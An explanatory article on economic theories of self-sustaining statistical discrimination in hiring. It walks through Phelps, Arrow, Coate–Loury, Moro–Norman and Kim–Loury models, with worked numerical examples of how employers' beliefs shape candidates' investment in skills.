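# Self-sustaining discrimination in hiring: how employers' beliefs shape candidates' investment in skills

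## Hiring with incomplete information: terms and two classic theories

Discrimination in hiring can sustain itself, even if the groups did not differ to begin with. Employers who expect little of a group may judge its members in a way that reduces how much they gain from skills. The members then acquire fewer skills, which confirms the employers' expectations. Economists have studied this cycle since the early 1970s as a form of statistical discrimination, in which employers who care only about productivity use a visible trait, such as race or sex, as a clue to something they cannot see.

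*Experience-Based Discrimination* (Fryer, Goeree and Holt, 2005) describes a classroom game that shows how this can happen. Students are randomly assigned to be employers, purple workers or green workers, and each worker decides whether to pay for a skill. According to Veconlab's *Statistical Discrimination*, a University of Virginia page on the same game, the employer sees the worker's color and a test result, but not the worker's cost or decision, and workers who paid are more likely to test well. Suppose that in the early rounds a few employers happen to hire purple workers without the skill, lose money on them and become wary of hiring more. Purple workers notice and stop paying for a skill that no longer gets them hired. By the later rounds the employers' wariness is justified, even though color was assigned at random.

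Veconlab reports that classes also commonly end with no color effect, and de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011), in *Discrimination in the Labor Market*, confirmed in their own experiment that the standard version of the game does not systematically produce discrimination. So the game shows only that unequal expectations can be enough to produce unequal skills.

### The terms

A *skill investment* is the worker's costly choice that the employer does not see. Purple and green workers are *ex ante identical groups*, meaning that both groups have the same distribution of abilities and investment costs before anyone acts.

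An employer's *belief* is the probability they assign to a candidate being qualified. The *prior* is the belief after seeing only the candidate's color, and the *posterior* is the belief after also seeing the test result. The test result is a *signal*, meaning evidence that some kinds of candidate produce more often than others. The *signal structure* is the probability of each result for each true level of productivity. Suppose three in four workers who invested pass the test, compared with one in four who did not, regardless of color. Employers think that half of green workers and a fifth of purple workers invest. Out of 100 purple workers, they therefore expect 15 passes from the 20 who invested and 20 from the 80 who did not, so a purple worker who passes is qualified with probability 15/35, or about 43%. The same calculation gives 75% for a green worker who passes.

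A *best response* is the choice that serves someone best given what everyone else is doing. If a qualified hire earns the employer as much as an unqualified one loses, the employer's best response is to hire anybody who is more likely than not to be qualified. Here, the employer hires green workers who pass the test and no purple workers. The *hiring standard* is the lowest test result at which an employer hires a member of a given group. It is a pass for green workers, while no result is high enough for purple workers. Workers in turn weigh their cost of investing against the *return to investment*, which is how much investing raises their chance of getting the job, multiplied by the value of the job. Investing raises a green worker's chance from one quarter to three quarters, so the return is half the value of the job, but a purple worker's return is zero because the employer won't hire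 them either way.

An *equilibrium* is a state in which everyone's choice is a best response to everyone else's and beliefs match the facts, so nobody can gain by changing only their own behavior. Suppose that in each group a fifth of the workers would acquire the skill for its own sake, another three tenths could acquire it for less than half the value of the job, and the rest would have to spend more than that. Then half of the green workers and a fifth of the purple workers invest, as employers believed they would. This is a *discriminatory equilibrium*. The same facts also allow two *impartial equilibria*, in which employers judge both groups by the same rule and both invest equally. Half of each group invests in one, and only a fifth in the other.

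An equilibrium is *stable* if small disturbances die out. If employers' estimate of the share of purple workers who are qualified rises from 20% to 22%, a purple worker who passes the test is still more likely than not to be unqualified. Purple workers therefore still gain nothing by investing, and the estimate falls back to 20%. If the estimate rises past 25%, however, passing becomes enough to get a purple worker hired, and the share who invest climbs to one half.

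Two choices are *strategic complements* when more of one makes more of the other worthwhile. If employers are readier to hire purple workers who pass, investing becomes more worthwhile for those workers, and if more of them invest, hiring those who pass becomes more worthwhile for employers. This mutual reinforcement lets the same facts support two outcomes. It would stop if employers thought that more than three quarters of a group had invested, because they would then hire even the workers who failed, and the skill would again help nobody get a job.

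### Prejudice and statistical discrimination

None of these employers dislikes purple workers, but the older economic theory of discrimination starts from dislike. Becker recalled in his *Nobel Lecture* that economists wrote little about discrimination before the 1950s. His 1957 book treated it as a taste. In Onuchic's (2023) summary of the model in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, employers dislike employing Black workers to varying degrees, even though these workers are just as productive as white ones. The market settles into near-complete segregation, with the less prejudiced firms hiring only Black workers and the more prejudiced firms hiring only white workers.

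The taste-based theory fits the evidence poorly. In *Some Models of Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market*, Arrow (1971) found that his model correctly implied segregation but wrongly implied no wage differences. Prejudice also costs employers money, so unprejudiced rivals should eventually take over the market. Onuchic describes later theorists' answer. If looking for work takes time and some employers refuse to hire Black workers, those workers gain less from continuing to search and will accept lower offers. Even unprejudiced firms then have a reason to offer them less, and competition no longer necessarily drives the prejudiced firms out. Taste therefore remains a possible cause of discrimination, but this explanation still requires some people to be prejudiced.

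Statistical discrimination requires only that information be scarce. Phelps (1972), in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, compares the employer to a traveler in a strange town who makes it a rule never to dine at the hotel. The traveler will sometimes miss a better meal, but the rule is reasonable if finding out about the restaurants is expensive enough and the traveler believes the hotel to be the worse choice at least half the time. An employer with no distaste for anyone may likewise use race or sex as a free substitute for facts that cost money to collect. Phelps did not offer this as an excuse, writing that "discrimination is no less damaging to its victims for being statistical."

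### Phelps: signals that employers read less accurately

In Phelps's model a test score equals the applicant's true skill plus a random error, and the employer predicts skill by mixing the score with what he or she believes about the applicant's group:

predicted skill = *r* × score + (1 − *r*) × group average

The weight *r* is the variance of skill divided by the sum of the variance of skill and the variance of the error. With a perfect test, *r* is one and the group is irrelevant. The noisier the test, the more the employer relies on the group average.

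Phelps spent most of his three pages on employers who believe that Black applicants have a lower average or a wider spread of ability. Employers who believe the average is lower will predict less ability for a Black applicant than for a white applicant with the same test score, but this explanation assumes much of what needs explaining. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, therefore called the assumption "disconcerting". They further developed a case that Phelps had mentioned only briefly at the end, in which the groups are equally able but the test measures ability less reliably for one of them. Their example was the Scholastic Aptitude Test, which predicted college grades less reliably for Black students than for white ones. Economists who call a theory Phelpsian now usually mean this case.

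For example, two groups might each have an average skill of 100, with *r* at 0.75 for one and 0.5 for the other. At a score of 120, the employer predicts a skill of 115 for a member of the well-measured group and 110 for a member of the badly measured one. At a score of 80, the predictions are 85 and 90. If pay equals predicted skill, strong candidates from the badly measured group lose and weak ones gain, but these effects cancel and both groups earn 100 on average. Aigner and Cain concluded that this was not economic discrimination, since equally able groups received equal average pay.

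Small changes to the set-up undo the cancellation. Aigner and Cain considered employers who dislike risk and so pay less to workers they are less sure about, but doubted that this could explain pay gaps of perhaps 10 to 30 percent between Black and white workers with the same schooling. They argued that large firms can absorb occasional bad hires, that employers who mind risk less would bid wages up, and that so large a penalty would give someone a reason to write a better test. Their other suggestion, more relevant to hiring, was that employers might take only candidates whose predicted skill is high. Weak candidates, whose predicted skill a noisy test tends to raise, would then still not be hired. In the extreme case, with a perfect test for white candidates, a worthless one for Black candidates and a bar set just above the average, employers hire the better half of the white candidates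 and no Black candidates.

Information also helps an employer put people in the right job. Chambers and Echenique (2018), in *A Characterization of "Phelpsian" Statistical Discrimination*, give an example with two tasks and two groups that have identical skills. One group's signals show clearly which task suits each member, while the other's leave some doubt, so average pay is 3/2 in the first group and 4/3 in the second. Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Discrimination and Statistical Informativeness*, proved a general version. If two groups are equally skilled but one has less informative signals, no firm pays that group more on average and some firms pay it less. When interviews cost money, some firms interview only the group with more informative signals, and no firm interviews only the other group. The equal average pay that Aigner and Cain started from therefore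 looks like a special case.

So far we have treated skills as fixed. In 1983, the economists Lundberg and Startz let workers invest in them, in a model described by Fang and Moro (2010) in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*. Each unit of investment raises a worker's productivity by *b*, but the employer sees productivity only through the test and gives it a weight of *r*, so pay rises by only *rb*. If the cost of each further unit is *c* times the amount already invested, workers invest *rb*/*c* units. With the weights above, the group that the test measures less accurately invests a third less than the other, although both start with the same endowments and costs.

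Phelps's approach assumes a difference between the groups, here in how accurately tests signal ability, and explains why equally able people fare differently. When candidates' investment in skills is added, it also explains why the groups' skills differ. It does not explain why the tests are less accurate for one group.

### Arrow: different expectations and nothing else

Kenneth Arrow's *The Theory of Discrimination*, a 1971 working paper that appeared in print in 1973, is the usual starting point for theories in which the groups differ only in what employers expect of them. As Fang and Moro reconstruct the argument, it requires that employers can see race for free, must spend money to find out whether a worker is skilled, and have some preconception about how common skill is in each group.

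Employers' low expectations of a group can sustain themselves when it costs money to find out who is skilled. Suppose a skilled worker adds $60,000 to a firm's output and testing one worker costs $5,000. If half of a group is skilled, the firm spends $10,000 on tests for each skilled worker it finds, and competition between firms pushes the skilled wage to $50,000. If only a fifth is skilled, the firm spends $25,000 for each one and can pay no more than $35,000. Workers decide whether to train by comparing the skilled wage with the unskilled one. Fewer of them train at the lower wage, so the group's skill level can settle at the low level employers expected.

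Fang and Moro point out that untrained workers who take a skilled job in this model eventually earn nothing, so they should never have accepted it. Later authors rebuilt the argument on sounder assumptions and kept its central idea. The next section covers the best-known version.

Arrow assumes that the groups have equal abilities and costs, and that the tests are equally good for both. The theory explains how inequality can persist without any underlying difference between the groups. Fang and Moro describe the result as a coordination failure, in which employers and the disfavored group are stuck in a worse equilibrium when a better one exists. The theory doesn't explain which group gets stuck, since that depends on history. Onuchic similarly criticizes economic theories of discrimination in general for explaining little about why one trait rather than another comes to matter.

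The two theories also imply different remedies. A test that measures both groups equally well would close the gap in Phelps's theory but change nothing in Arrow's, where the tests are already equally accurate. Both problems may well occur together, particularly if employers choose how carefully to evaluate each candidate. *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination* (2022) combines the theories in this way, with unequal effort by candidates and unequal attention from employers reinforcing each other.

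### Correct beliefs and mistaken ones

In Arrow's theory, employers are right about how many workers in the disfavored group are qualified, which is what matters to their profits. In the purple and green example, a fifth of purple workers are qualified, and an employer with perfect records would have no reason to revise that estimate. Employers would be wrong to believe that purple workers are less able, or that they would not invest in skills if employers treated them like green workers. But an employer does not need to believe either to turn purple workers away.

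Employers' beliefs can also simply be wrong. If half of purple workers had invested but employers believed only a fifth had, they would be passing over people worth hiring. Aigner and Cain thought such errors would not last in a competitive market unless all current and potential employers made the same one, because those who erred least would expand at the expense of the rest. But employers learn about workers largely by hiring them. *Experience-Based Discrimination*, a later article in the *American Economic Journal* that shares its main title with the classroom study, models how a bad early experience can stop the hiring that would have corrected the employer's mistake.

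An employer's mistaken belief can also become true. If employers wrongly believe that only a fifth of purple workers are skilled, they will hire none of them. Purple workers will then gain nothing by investing in skills, and the skilled share will soon fall to a fifth. Evidence that employers judge a group accurately today is therefore not evidence that they always did, or that the group initially differed from others.

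### The loop

Employers start with a belief about a group. Based on that belief, they decide how closely to examine its candidates, which is their *screening intensity*, and how good a result to require before hiring. These two choices determine how much a candidate gains by investing in skills, and candidates invest accordingly. Employers then form their next belief about the group from what they find among its candidates.

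Usually, the same employer examines candidates and decides whom to hire. Under *separation*, one party would choose what to learn about candidates and another would decide whom to hire. A testing agency, for instance, might closely examine purple candidates whom an employer would not bother to examine. But the employer would still interpret the results using its prior beliefs, which is why a purple worker who passed in the example was judged only 43% likely to be qualified, even though everyone took the same test. Separation can break the loop only if it changes employers' information enough to change whom they hire, and if candidates can count on that change when deciding whether to invest in skills.

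## How a pessimistic belief about a group makes itself true

The best-known version of Arrow's argument is in Coate and Loury's *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993). In Arrow's theory, employers pay the disfavored group less for the same work. Coate and Loury pointed out that such unequal pay is flagrantly illegal and relatively easy to detect, so they held the wage fixed and let employers discriminate only in deciding who gets the better job, which is much harder for an outsider to prove.

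In their model, many identical employers meet candidates at random. Every candidate can do an ordinary job but would prefer a more demanding one, which is worth *w* more to them. Only candidates who invested beforehand, for example by working hard at school or developing good work habits, can do the demanding job well. Investing takes more effort for some people than for others, but the effort required has the same distribution in both groups. An employer gains x_q by giving the demanding job to a qualified candidate and loses x_u by giving it to an unqualified one. Before deciding, the employer sees the candidate's group and a test result. The test could be an exam, an interview or a period of observation at work, so the model fits promotion as well as hiring.

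Candidates must decide whether to invest in skills before they know which employer they will meet, so they have to guess what hiring standard they will face. Employers set that standard by guessing how many candidates invested, because they can't see who did.

### The employer's standard

Let *p* be the share of a group that employers believe to be qualified. Test results run from 0 to 1. Write f_q(t) for how common a result of *t* is among qualified candidates and f_u(t) for how common it is among unqualified ones. The higher the result, the more it favors the view that the candidate is qualified. The employer hires as long as the expected gain is at least as large as the expected loss, so the hiring standard *s* is the result at which the two are equal:

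p · f_q(s) · x_q = (1 − p) · f_u(s) · x_u

If an employer thinks less of a group, *p* falls, so the left side shrinks and the right side grows. To restore the balance, the employer has to raise the standard to a result that is more typical of qualified candidates.

Suppose f_q(t) = 2t and f_u(t) = 2(1 − t), so that qualified candidates tend to get higher results. Suppose also that the employer gains 1 from a good hire and loses 1 from a bad one. The standard is then *s* = 1 − *p*. If employers believe that a fifth of purple candidates are qualified, the odds against a purple candidate being qualified are four to one. A result of 0.8 is four times as common among qualified candidates as among unqualified ones, which makes the odds even, so 0.8 is the standard. If employers believe that three fifths of green candidates are qualified, the standard for them is 0.4, so a green candidate with a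 result of 0.6 is hired and a purple candidate with the same result is not.

### What an investment is worth

Let F_q(s) be the chance that a qualified candidate falls short of the standard, and F_u(s) the same chance for an unqualified candidate. The return to investment is then:

w · [F_u(s) − F_q(s)]

In the example, a qualified candidate gets the job with probability 1 − s² and an unqualified one with probability (1 − s)². If *w* is 1, the return is 2s(1 − s), which equals 2p(1 − p).

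The return to investing first rises and then falls as the standard goes up. It is zero at a standard of 0, where everybody gets the job, and at a standard of 1, where nobody does. When employers raise the standard slightly, the candidates who lose out are those who scored just above the old one. As long as such scores are more common among the unqualified, the increase mostly hurts people who did not invest, so the return rises. Once such scores are more common among the qualified, a further increase mostly hurts people who did invest, and the return falls. The return therefore peaks at the standard where f_u and f_q are equal. In the example, this standard is 0.5 and the return there is 0.5.

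Candidates may therefore have little reason to invest if employers are either too strict or too lenient. Quotas have uncertain effects in this model for the same reason, since they can lead employers to lower the standard for one group.

### Two beliefs that sustain themselves

A candidate invests if the cost is no higher than the return. Let G(c) be the share of a group whose cost is at most *c*. Employers' belief is correct if

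p = G(w · [F_u(s) − F_q(s)])

where *s* is the standard that employers set when they believe *p*. Every *p* that satisfies this equation is an equilibrium for the group.

Suppose that among both purple and green candidates, investing costs nothing for 20%, 0.4 for another 40% and 0.9 for the remaining 40%. The candidates with no cost always invest, and those with a cost of 0.9 never do, because the return never exceeds 0.5. The share who invest therefore depends on the middle 40%, who invest only if the return is at least 0.4.

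| Share employers believe qualified | Standard | Qualified candidates hired | Unqualified candidates hired | Return | Share who invest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 36% | 4% | 0.32 | 20% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 44% | 6% | 0.38 | 20% |
| 30% | 0.70 | 51% | 9% | 0.42 | 60% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 75% | 25% | 0.50 | 60% |
| 60% | 0.40 | 84% | 36% | 0.48 | 60% |
| 80% | 0.20 | 96% | 64% | 0.32 | 20% |

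The belief in the first column matches the behavior in the last column at 20% and at 60%. So if employers believe that 20% of purple candidates and 60% of green candidates are qualified, they are right about both groups. In this discriminatory equilibrium, a purple candidate who invested has a 36% chance of getting the job, the same as a green candidate who didn't invest.

Employers' own records would support their belief. They hire about 10% of purple candidates and 65% of green ones. About 69% of the purple workers they hire turn out to be qualified, compared with 78% of the green workers, even though the purple workers had to meet a standard twice as high. Somebody who looked only at these success rates might conclude that employers were too generous to purple candidates.

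### Stability

Coate and Loury test whether each equilibrium is stable by assuming that employers expect each generation to have the same share of qualified candidates as they found in the previous one. If employers start out believing that 25% of purple candidates are qualified, they find that only 20% are, and their belief settles there. If they start at 30%, they find that 60% are qualified. Both equilibria are therefore stable.

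A tipping point lies between them at about 27.6%, where the return is exactly 0.4 and the candidates in the middle are indifferent to investing. If just under a fifth of those candidates invested, employers' belief would again be correct, making this a third equilibrium. But the slightest error moves the group away from it, and Coate and Loury doubt that such an equilibrium could support lasting discrimination.

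The last row of the table shows that too much optimism about a group can also lower the share who are qualified. Employers who believe that 80% of a group are qualified hire nearly two thirds of its unqualified candidates. The candidates in the middle therefore stop investing, the qualified share falls to 20%, and once employers notice, the group is in the bad equilibrium. If 60% of the group are qualified at the start, this happens only if employers overestimate that share by more than 12 percentage points.

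### When the facts allow more than one outcome

Coate and Loury show the general case on a graph with the standard on one axis and the qualified share on the other. The employers' curve gives the standard they set for each belief about the qualified share. It slopes downward because they set a lower standard for groups they believe are more qualified. The candidates' curve gives the share who invest at each standard and is hump-shaped, like the return. The equilibria are the points where the curves cross. At most one can lie on the rising side of the hump, where the standard is fairly low, and any others must lie on the falling side, where a stricter standard discourages investment.

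Under fairly weak conditions, they prove that if the candidates' curve rises above the employers' curve anywhere, there are at least two equilibria in which some candidates invest. This must happen if the job is valuable enough to candidates, or if employers gain enough from a good hire compared with what they lose from a bad one. The proof doesn't depend on a particular formula for costs or test results, but it assumes that nobody can become qualified for free. Under that assumption, the belief that nobody in a group is qualified always sustains itself, because employers then hire nobody from the group and its members have no reason to invest. This cannot happen in the worked example, where a fifth of each group qualifies at no cost.

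The argument requires multiple equilibria. In this model, nothing that happens to green candidates affects purple ones, so any equilibrium that holds for one group could also hold for both. *Statistical Discrimination in Ratings-Guided Markets* (2020), which studies discrimination between sellers whom buyers judge by their ratings, therefore notes that Coate and Loury's model produces discrimination if and only if it has more than one impartial equilibrium (one in which both groups are treated alike). The paper considers this a weakness because its own model can produce discrimination without that condition.

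In the worked example, if the middle 40% had a cost of 0.3 instead of 0.4, they would invest even when employers thought poorly of them, and 60% of each group would invest. If their cost were 0.55, they would never invest, and only 20% of each group would. Low expectations can reduce a group's investment only when many people have costs in between. So the model shows that identical groups can end up unequal, but it gives no reason to expect this in every occupation. We would need to know how many people's decisions to invest depend on how employers treat them.

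### Who would gain from the better equilibrium

Both employers and candidates do better when more candidates invest. In the example, an employer earns an average of 0.04 per purple candidate and 0.36 per green one. If purple candidates moved to the better equilibrium, those who can invest at no cost would have an 84% chance of getting the job, up from 36%. Those with the middle cost would end up with 0.44 after subtracting the cost of investing, compared with 0.04 now. Even those who never invest would have a 36% chance, up from 4%.

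Green candidates would lose nothing. Onuchic stresses that the two groups' interests do not conflict in this model, because employers have as many good jobs as there are candidates worth hiring. This strong assumption makes the persistence of discrimination more puzzling, since nobody benefits from it.

Employers who earn nine times as much from a green candidate as from a purple one would rather not consider purple candidates at all, or would offer green candidates higher wages to attract them. Coate and Loury also assume that fair-hiring and equal-pay laws prevent employers from doing either.

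### Why nobody can leave the bad equilibrium alone

Investing would raise a middle-cost purple candidate's chance of getting the job from 4% to 36%. That increase is worth 0.32, but investing would cost 0.4, so the candidate would lose 0.08. Employers cannot see who invested and judge every purple candidate by the group's average, which one person's decision barely affects.

Yet that decision would help others. Coate and Loury observe that candidates deciding whether to invest ignore how a higher qualified share would lead employers to lower the standard for everyone. In the example, if employers noticed one extra investor and adjusted their standard, the tiny improvements in all other purple candidates' chances would add up to about 0.64, eight times what the investor loses. Nobody compensates the investor for this benefit.

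A large enough group could succeed by investing together. Out of 1,000 purple candidates, 200 already invest. If 77 more did so, the share would pass the tipping point, and once employers recognized this, the other candidates in the middle would want to invest too. But those 77 would have to invest while employers still judged them by what earlier candidates did. They would also have to trust each other to invest, because none of them can see whether the others are doing so.

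An individual employer can't break the equilibrium either. Suppose one employer understands the mechanism and lowers its standard for purple candidates to 0.4. Candidates don't know which employer they will meet, so this hardly affects their decision to invest. The employer hires more unqualified people and goes from earning 0.04 per purple candidate to losing 0.12. If all employers lowered their standards together, and candidates knew in advance that they would, each employer would earn 0.36 per purple candidate. Coate and Loury conclude that breaking the equilibrium would take concerted action by employers or government intervention.

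This argument depends on employers being small. In a firm that promotes from within, workers' suitability may depend on what they learned in their early years there, and the firm's promotion standard affects how hard they try to learn it. Coate and Loury note that such a firm could still discriminate if it wrongly believed that minority workers had less innate ability, because its experience would seem to confirm the belief. But if it understood that its standard affected how much workers learned, it would experiment with different standards. In the example, a firm that openly committed to a standard of 0.4 for purple workers would raise its earnings ninefold.

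Competition among employers might also help. Coate and Loury assume that all employers hold the same beliefs and meet candidates at random. They leave open the case where employers begin with different beliefs and candidates have some choice of where to apply. Candidates who had invested would then presumably seek out the more optimistic employers, who would see better purple applicants than their rivals. The size of this effect depends on whether candidates can learn employers' standards before deciding whether to invest.

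### How history determines which group is stuck

Like Arrow's theory, Coate and Loury's model does not explain why one group rather than the other is stuck. Kim and Loury acknowledged in *Group Reputation and the Dynamics of Statistical Discrimination* that the earlier literature had not explained where employers' beliefs come from or how a group reaches one equilibrium or the other.

One possible explanation is that the groups used to be different. Suppose that both start in the good equilibrium, and that purple children then have much worse schools for a generation, which raises the cost of investing for those in the middle from 0.4 to 0.55. Only 20% of purple candidates invest, and employers learn to expect this. Later the schools become equal and the cost returns to 0.4. But purple candidates now face a standard of 0.8 and a return of 0.32, so those in the middle still don't invest, and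 the inequality persists. Unless employers' beliefs change, purple candidates in the middle would start investing again only if the cost fell below 0.32, whereas their green counterparts would keep investing at any cost up to 0.48.

In *The Dynamics of Collective Reputation*, Levin (2009) studied this kind of persistence in a model where conditions change randomly over time. A group with a good reputation can keep it even when conditions turn unfavorable, while better conditions may not help a group with a bad one. Two groups can therefore be "ex ante identical" today even if a long history of unequal treatment explains their different positions.

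### Can optimism be enough?

*Collective Reputation and the Dynamics of Statistical Discrimination* (Kim and Loury, 2018) argues that discrimination is harder to end than models like Coate and Loury's can make it look, because a group's reputation depends on people who made their decisions long ago. If the bad equilibrium rested only on expectations, everybody could apparently leave it by expecting something better.

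In the model, workers retire at a steady rate and newcomers replace them. Newcomers decide once, at the start of their careers, whether to invest in skills. Employers test workers repeatedly but cannot tell young workers from old ones, so they judge newcomers by the average of the whole group. A test can prove that a worker is qualified, prove that the worker is unqualified, or give an unclear result. Employers give workers with unclear results the benefit of the doubt only if the share of qualified workers in their group is high enough. Newcomers must therefore estimate when employers will begin to treat their group better, and they give less weight to later benefits.

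In the worked example, suppose that one fortieth of workers retire each year and that the job is still worth 1 in total over a career. At the start, 20% of purple workers are qualified, and from today every purple newcomer with the middle cost invests. The qualified share still takes more than eight years to pass 27.6% and about 55 years to reach 50%. Today's newcomers would spend much of their careers facing standards that reflect older workers' decisions.

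If newcomers are certain that everyone in their position will invest from now on, whether they invest too depends on how much they discount future income. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the return averages about 0.41 over their careers, slightly more than the cost of 0.40, so they invest and their expectation can come true. Pessimism can also be self-fulfilling at this rate, because the return stays at 0.32 if newcomers expect nobody else to invest. At a rate of 10%, the return averages only about 0.38 even with the optimistic expectation, so newcomers will not invest and the group cannot recover through optimism alone. Kim and Loury call this a *reputation trap*.

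The outcome also depends on what share of the group is qualified at the start. At the 10% rate, purple workers would be in the trap if fewer than about 22% of them were qualified. Between 22% and 29%, the outcome would depend on what newcomers expected. Above 29%, investing would be worthwhile even for a newcomer who expected no later candidates in the middle to invest, and the group would recover in any case. Kim and Loury took this distinction from the economist Paul Krugman, who called the range in which expectations determine the outcome the *overlap*. Outside that range, history determines it. Kim and Loury infer that a policy meant to encourage a group may achieve little unless it also shortens the wait for better treatment.

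The trap is weaker if employers can see how old candidates are, as they often can when hiring for a first job. They could then form a separate belief about young purple workers and revise it within a few years. But newcomers may not look as far ahead as Kim and Loury assume. *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* (Somerstep, Ritov and Sun, 2024) describes a similar turnover of workers, except that newcomers respond to the hiring policy in force when they enter. Purple newcomers who did this would see a return of 0.32 and would not invest, however patient they were.

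Kim and Loury also describe a different kind of trap, from a 2006 model by Antonovics, in which discrimination lowers one generation's wages and leaves parents with less money to invest in their children's skills. The groups then come to differ in more than what employers believe about them, so changing those beliefs alone would not make the groups equal at once.

### Can chance end it?

A group might also escape a pessimistic belief by luck. *The Dynamics of Statistical Discrimination* (Blume, 2006) models a market with random fluctuations, in which employers and workers learn from experience. An unusual run of good or bad candidates occasionally shifts employers' beliefs enough to move the market from one equilibrium to another. In the long run, the market spends most of its time near the equilibrium that is hardest to leave, regardless of where it started. Blume also found that a policy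 can change which equilibrium that is without changing the set of possible equilibria.

If the groups really are identical, this seems to imply that both should eventually spend most of their time in the same state, and that discrimination between them is temporary, though it could last a very long time. Suppose employers estimate the qualified share of purple workers from a random sample of 100, when the true share is 20%. About 3% of such samples would contain at least 28 qualified workers, which is enough to pass the tipping point. With a sample of 1,000, employers would practically never find the 277 or more they would need. In a large labor market where employers learn from plenty of evidence, chance is therefore unlikely to move a group past the tipping point within anyone's lifetime. Chance could matter more in a small occupation, or where employers have seen only a few members of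 the group.

### Do disfavored groups gain less from skills?

In every discriminatory equilibrium of Coate and Loury's model, the group with fewer qualified members has a lower return from investing in skills, a prediction that we can compare with evidence. Both groups have the same costs, so fewer purple candidates will invest only if they gain less by investing. In the example, the return is 0.32 for purple candidates and 0.48 for green candidates.

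*A Search Model of Statistical Discrimination* (2020) cites Neal and Johnson (1996) and Neal (2006), who argued that Black Americans have stronger incentives to acquire skills than white Americans. If so, a Black–white gap in skills must have a cause other than weak incentives, such as higher costs of acquiring skills. This is a serious objection to using the model as a general account of racial inequality in the American labor market. It is a weaker objection to the narrower claim that employers' low expectations discourage people from investing in skills for particular jobs, especially skills that employers find hard to observe, because an average across the whole labor market could hide such cases.

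The search model avoids the problem by taking skills as given. In this model, employers hire from the unemployed, whose average skill can differ from their whole group's, so employers may treat two equally skilled groups differently. How they treat one group also affects the other group's incentives, which cannot happen in Coate and Loury's model.

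## How the groups' outcomes depend on each other and on employers' own investments

In Coate and Loury's model, purple workers could move to the better equilibrium without making green workers worse off. Moro and Norman (2004), in *A general equilibrium model of statistical discrimination*, consider this a weakness. Governments have made great efforts to keep some groups out of well-paid work, for example under apartheid in South Africa and the Jim Crow laws in the American South. Such laws are hard to explain if discrimination doesn't benefit the favored group. Moro and Norman therefore built a model in which one group gains when the other invests less.

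### Two jobs that need each other

In this model, firms need two kinds of labor. Anyone can do the simple job, but only workers who invested in skills can do the complex one. The jobs are complements, meaning that each kind of labor adds more to output when there is more of the other. Firms still can't see who invested and rely on a test result and the worker's group. But wages are no longer fixed. Firms compete for workers until each worker earns what he or she can be expected to add to output:

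pay in the simple job = what one more simple worker adds

pay in the complex job = probability that the worker is qualified × what one more qualified worker adds

The return to investment is now the increase in expected pay from having invested.

Suppose that more green workers invest. Firms then have more qualified workers for the complex job, so each additional one adds less to output, while each additional worker in the simple job adds more. This narrows the pay gap between the two jobs for both groups. Green workers also benefit, because employers now have more confidence in a green worker who passes the test. Purple workers face the narrower gap without this benefit, so they gain less from investing than before.

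This result requires both hidden skills and complementary jobs. If firms could see who was qualified, a narrower pay gap would reduce the return equally in both groups. If the jobs were not complements, so that output was just the sum of what each worker produced, firms could treat each group separately. Moro and Norman show that discrimination would then be purely a coordination failure again, even with competitive wages.

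### An example with one impartial equilibrium

In Moro and Norman's numerical example, half of the workers belong to the purple group. Two thirds of qualified workers and one third of unqualified workers pass the test. Output is the square root of the product of the number of qualified workers in the complex job and the number of workers in the simple job. If one unit of output is worth $100,000, the cost of acquiring the skill is spread evenly across workers from −$2,000 to $18,000, so a tenth of each group would acquire it even if it didn't raise their pay.

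| | Impartial equilibrium, both groups | Discriminatory equilibrium, green | Discriminatory equilibrium, purple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who invest | 26.9% | 54.8% | 10% |
| Pay after passing the test | $38,000 | $57,600 | $30,700 |
| Pay after failing | $27,900 | $30,700 | $30,700 |
| Return to investment | $3,400 | $9,000 | $0 |
| Expected pay of those who invest | $34,600 | $48,700 | $30,700 |
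| Expected pay of those who don't | $31,300 | $39,700 | $30,700 |

In the discriminatory equilibrium, all purple workers do the simple job, whatever their test result. Discrimination is possible here even though the model has only one impartial equilibrium, whereas in Coate and Loury's model, having only one would rule discrimination out.

The impartial equilibrium is also unstable. If the share of green workers who invest rose from 26.9% to 35%, their return would rise from $3,400 to $4,200, while the purple return would fall to $1,600. If each generation then responded to the previous generation's pay, as Coate and Loury assume, the gap between the groups would widen until they reached the discriminatory equilibrium. In this example, a small accident is enough to start the process and determine which group ends up better off.

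### Why the favored group gains

Green workers gain mainly because a pass is stronger evidence that they are qualified. A green worker who passes has a 71% chance of being qualified, up from 42% in the impartial equilibrium. Even green workers who don't invest benefit, since a third of them pass anyway and earn the higher pay.

Moro and Norman prove more generally that, if there is only one impartial equilibrium, the group that invests more is better off on average in any discriminatory equilibrium. Their proof treats the groups like two countries that trade labor. The group that invests more could always do as well as it would alone, and it does better by trading with a group that supplies mostly simple labor.

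Purple workers lose in this example, but most of them lose little. Those who invest in neither equilibrium expect $600 less than in the impartial one, while their green counterparts expect $8,400 more. Total output is also higher, at about $37,700 per worker compared with $32,200, partly because more people invest and partly because firms can infer more from a worker's group about who is qualified, so they put fewer people in the wrong job. But the extra investment comes from green workers with fairly high costs, while purple workers with lower costs don't invest. Moro and Norman therefore draw no general conclusion about whether society gains.

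Both groups can even be better off under discrimination than in the impartial equilibrium. If the cost of investing ranges from $3,000 to $23,000, nobody invests in the only impartial equilibrium, and nothing gets produced because both jobs are essential. In a discriminatory equilibrium, 39% of green workers invest and everybody earns something. Purple workers would do better if the groups swapped places, which is also an equilibrium.

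These results depend on how the labor market works. *Racial Discrimination in Labor Markets with Posted Wage Offers* (Lang, Manove and Dickens, 2012) models a market in which firms announce wages and workers then choose where to apply. In that market, discrimination lowers net output and the wages of both black and white workers, so white workers would have a financial reason to want it to end.

### Why the disfavored group can't move alone

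In Coate and Loury's model, purple workers could escape discrimination if enough of them invested together. This would fail in Moro and Norman's example. If 54.8% of purple workers invested and green workers carried on as before, more workers would pass the test than firms wanted for the complex job. Firms would put some of them in the simple job, and everyone who passed would earn about $42,100 in either job. Passing the test would no longer raise anybody's pay, so neither group would gain by investing.

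A smaller effort would also fail, because as long as 54.8% of green workers invest, the return for purple workers is zero unless more than 54.8% of them invest too. Purple workers who invested would regret it, even if every employer immediately recognized that they had the skill. If the purple group had a labor market to itself, 26.9% of its members would invest. For the purple group to reach that share in a shared market, the green share would have to fall by half.

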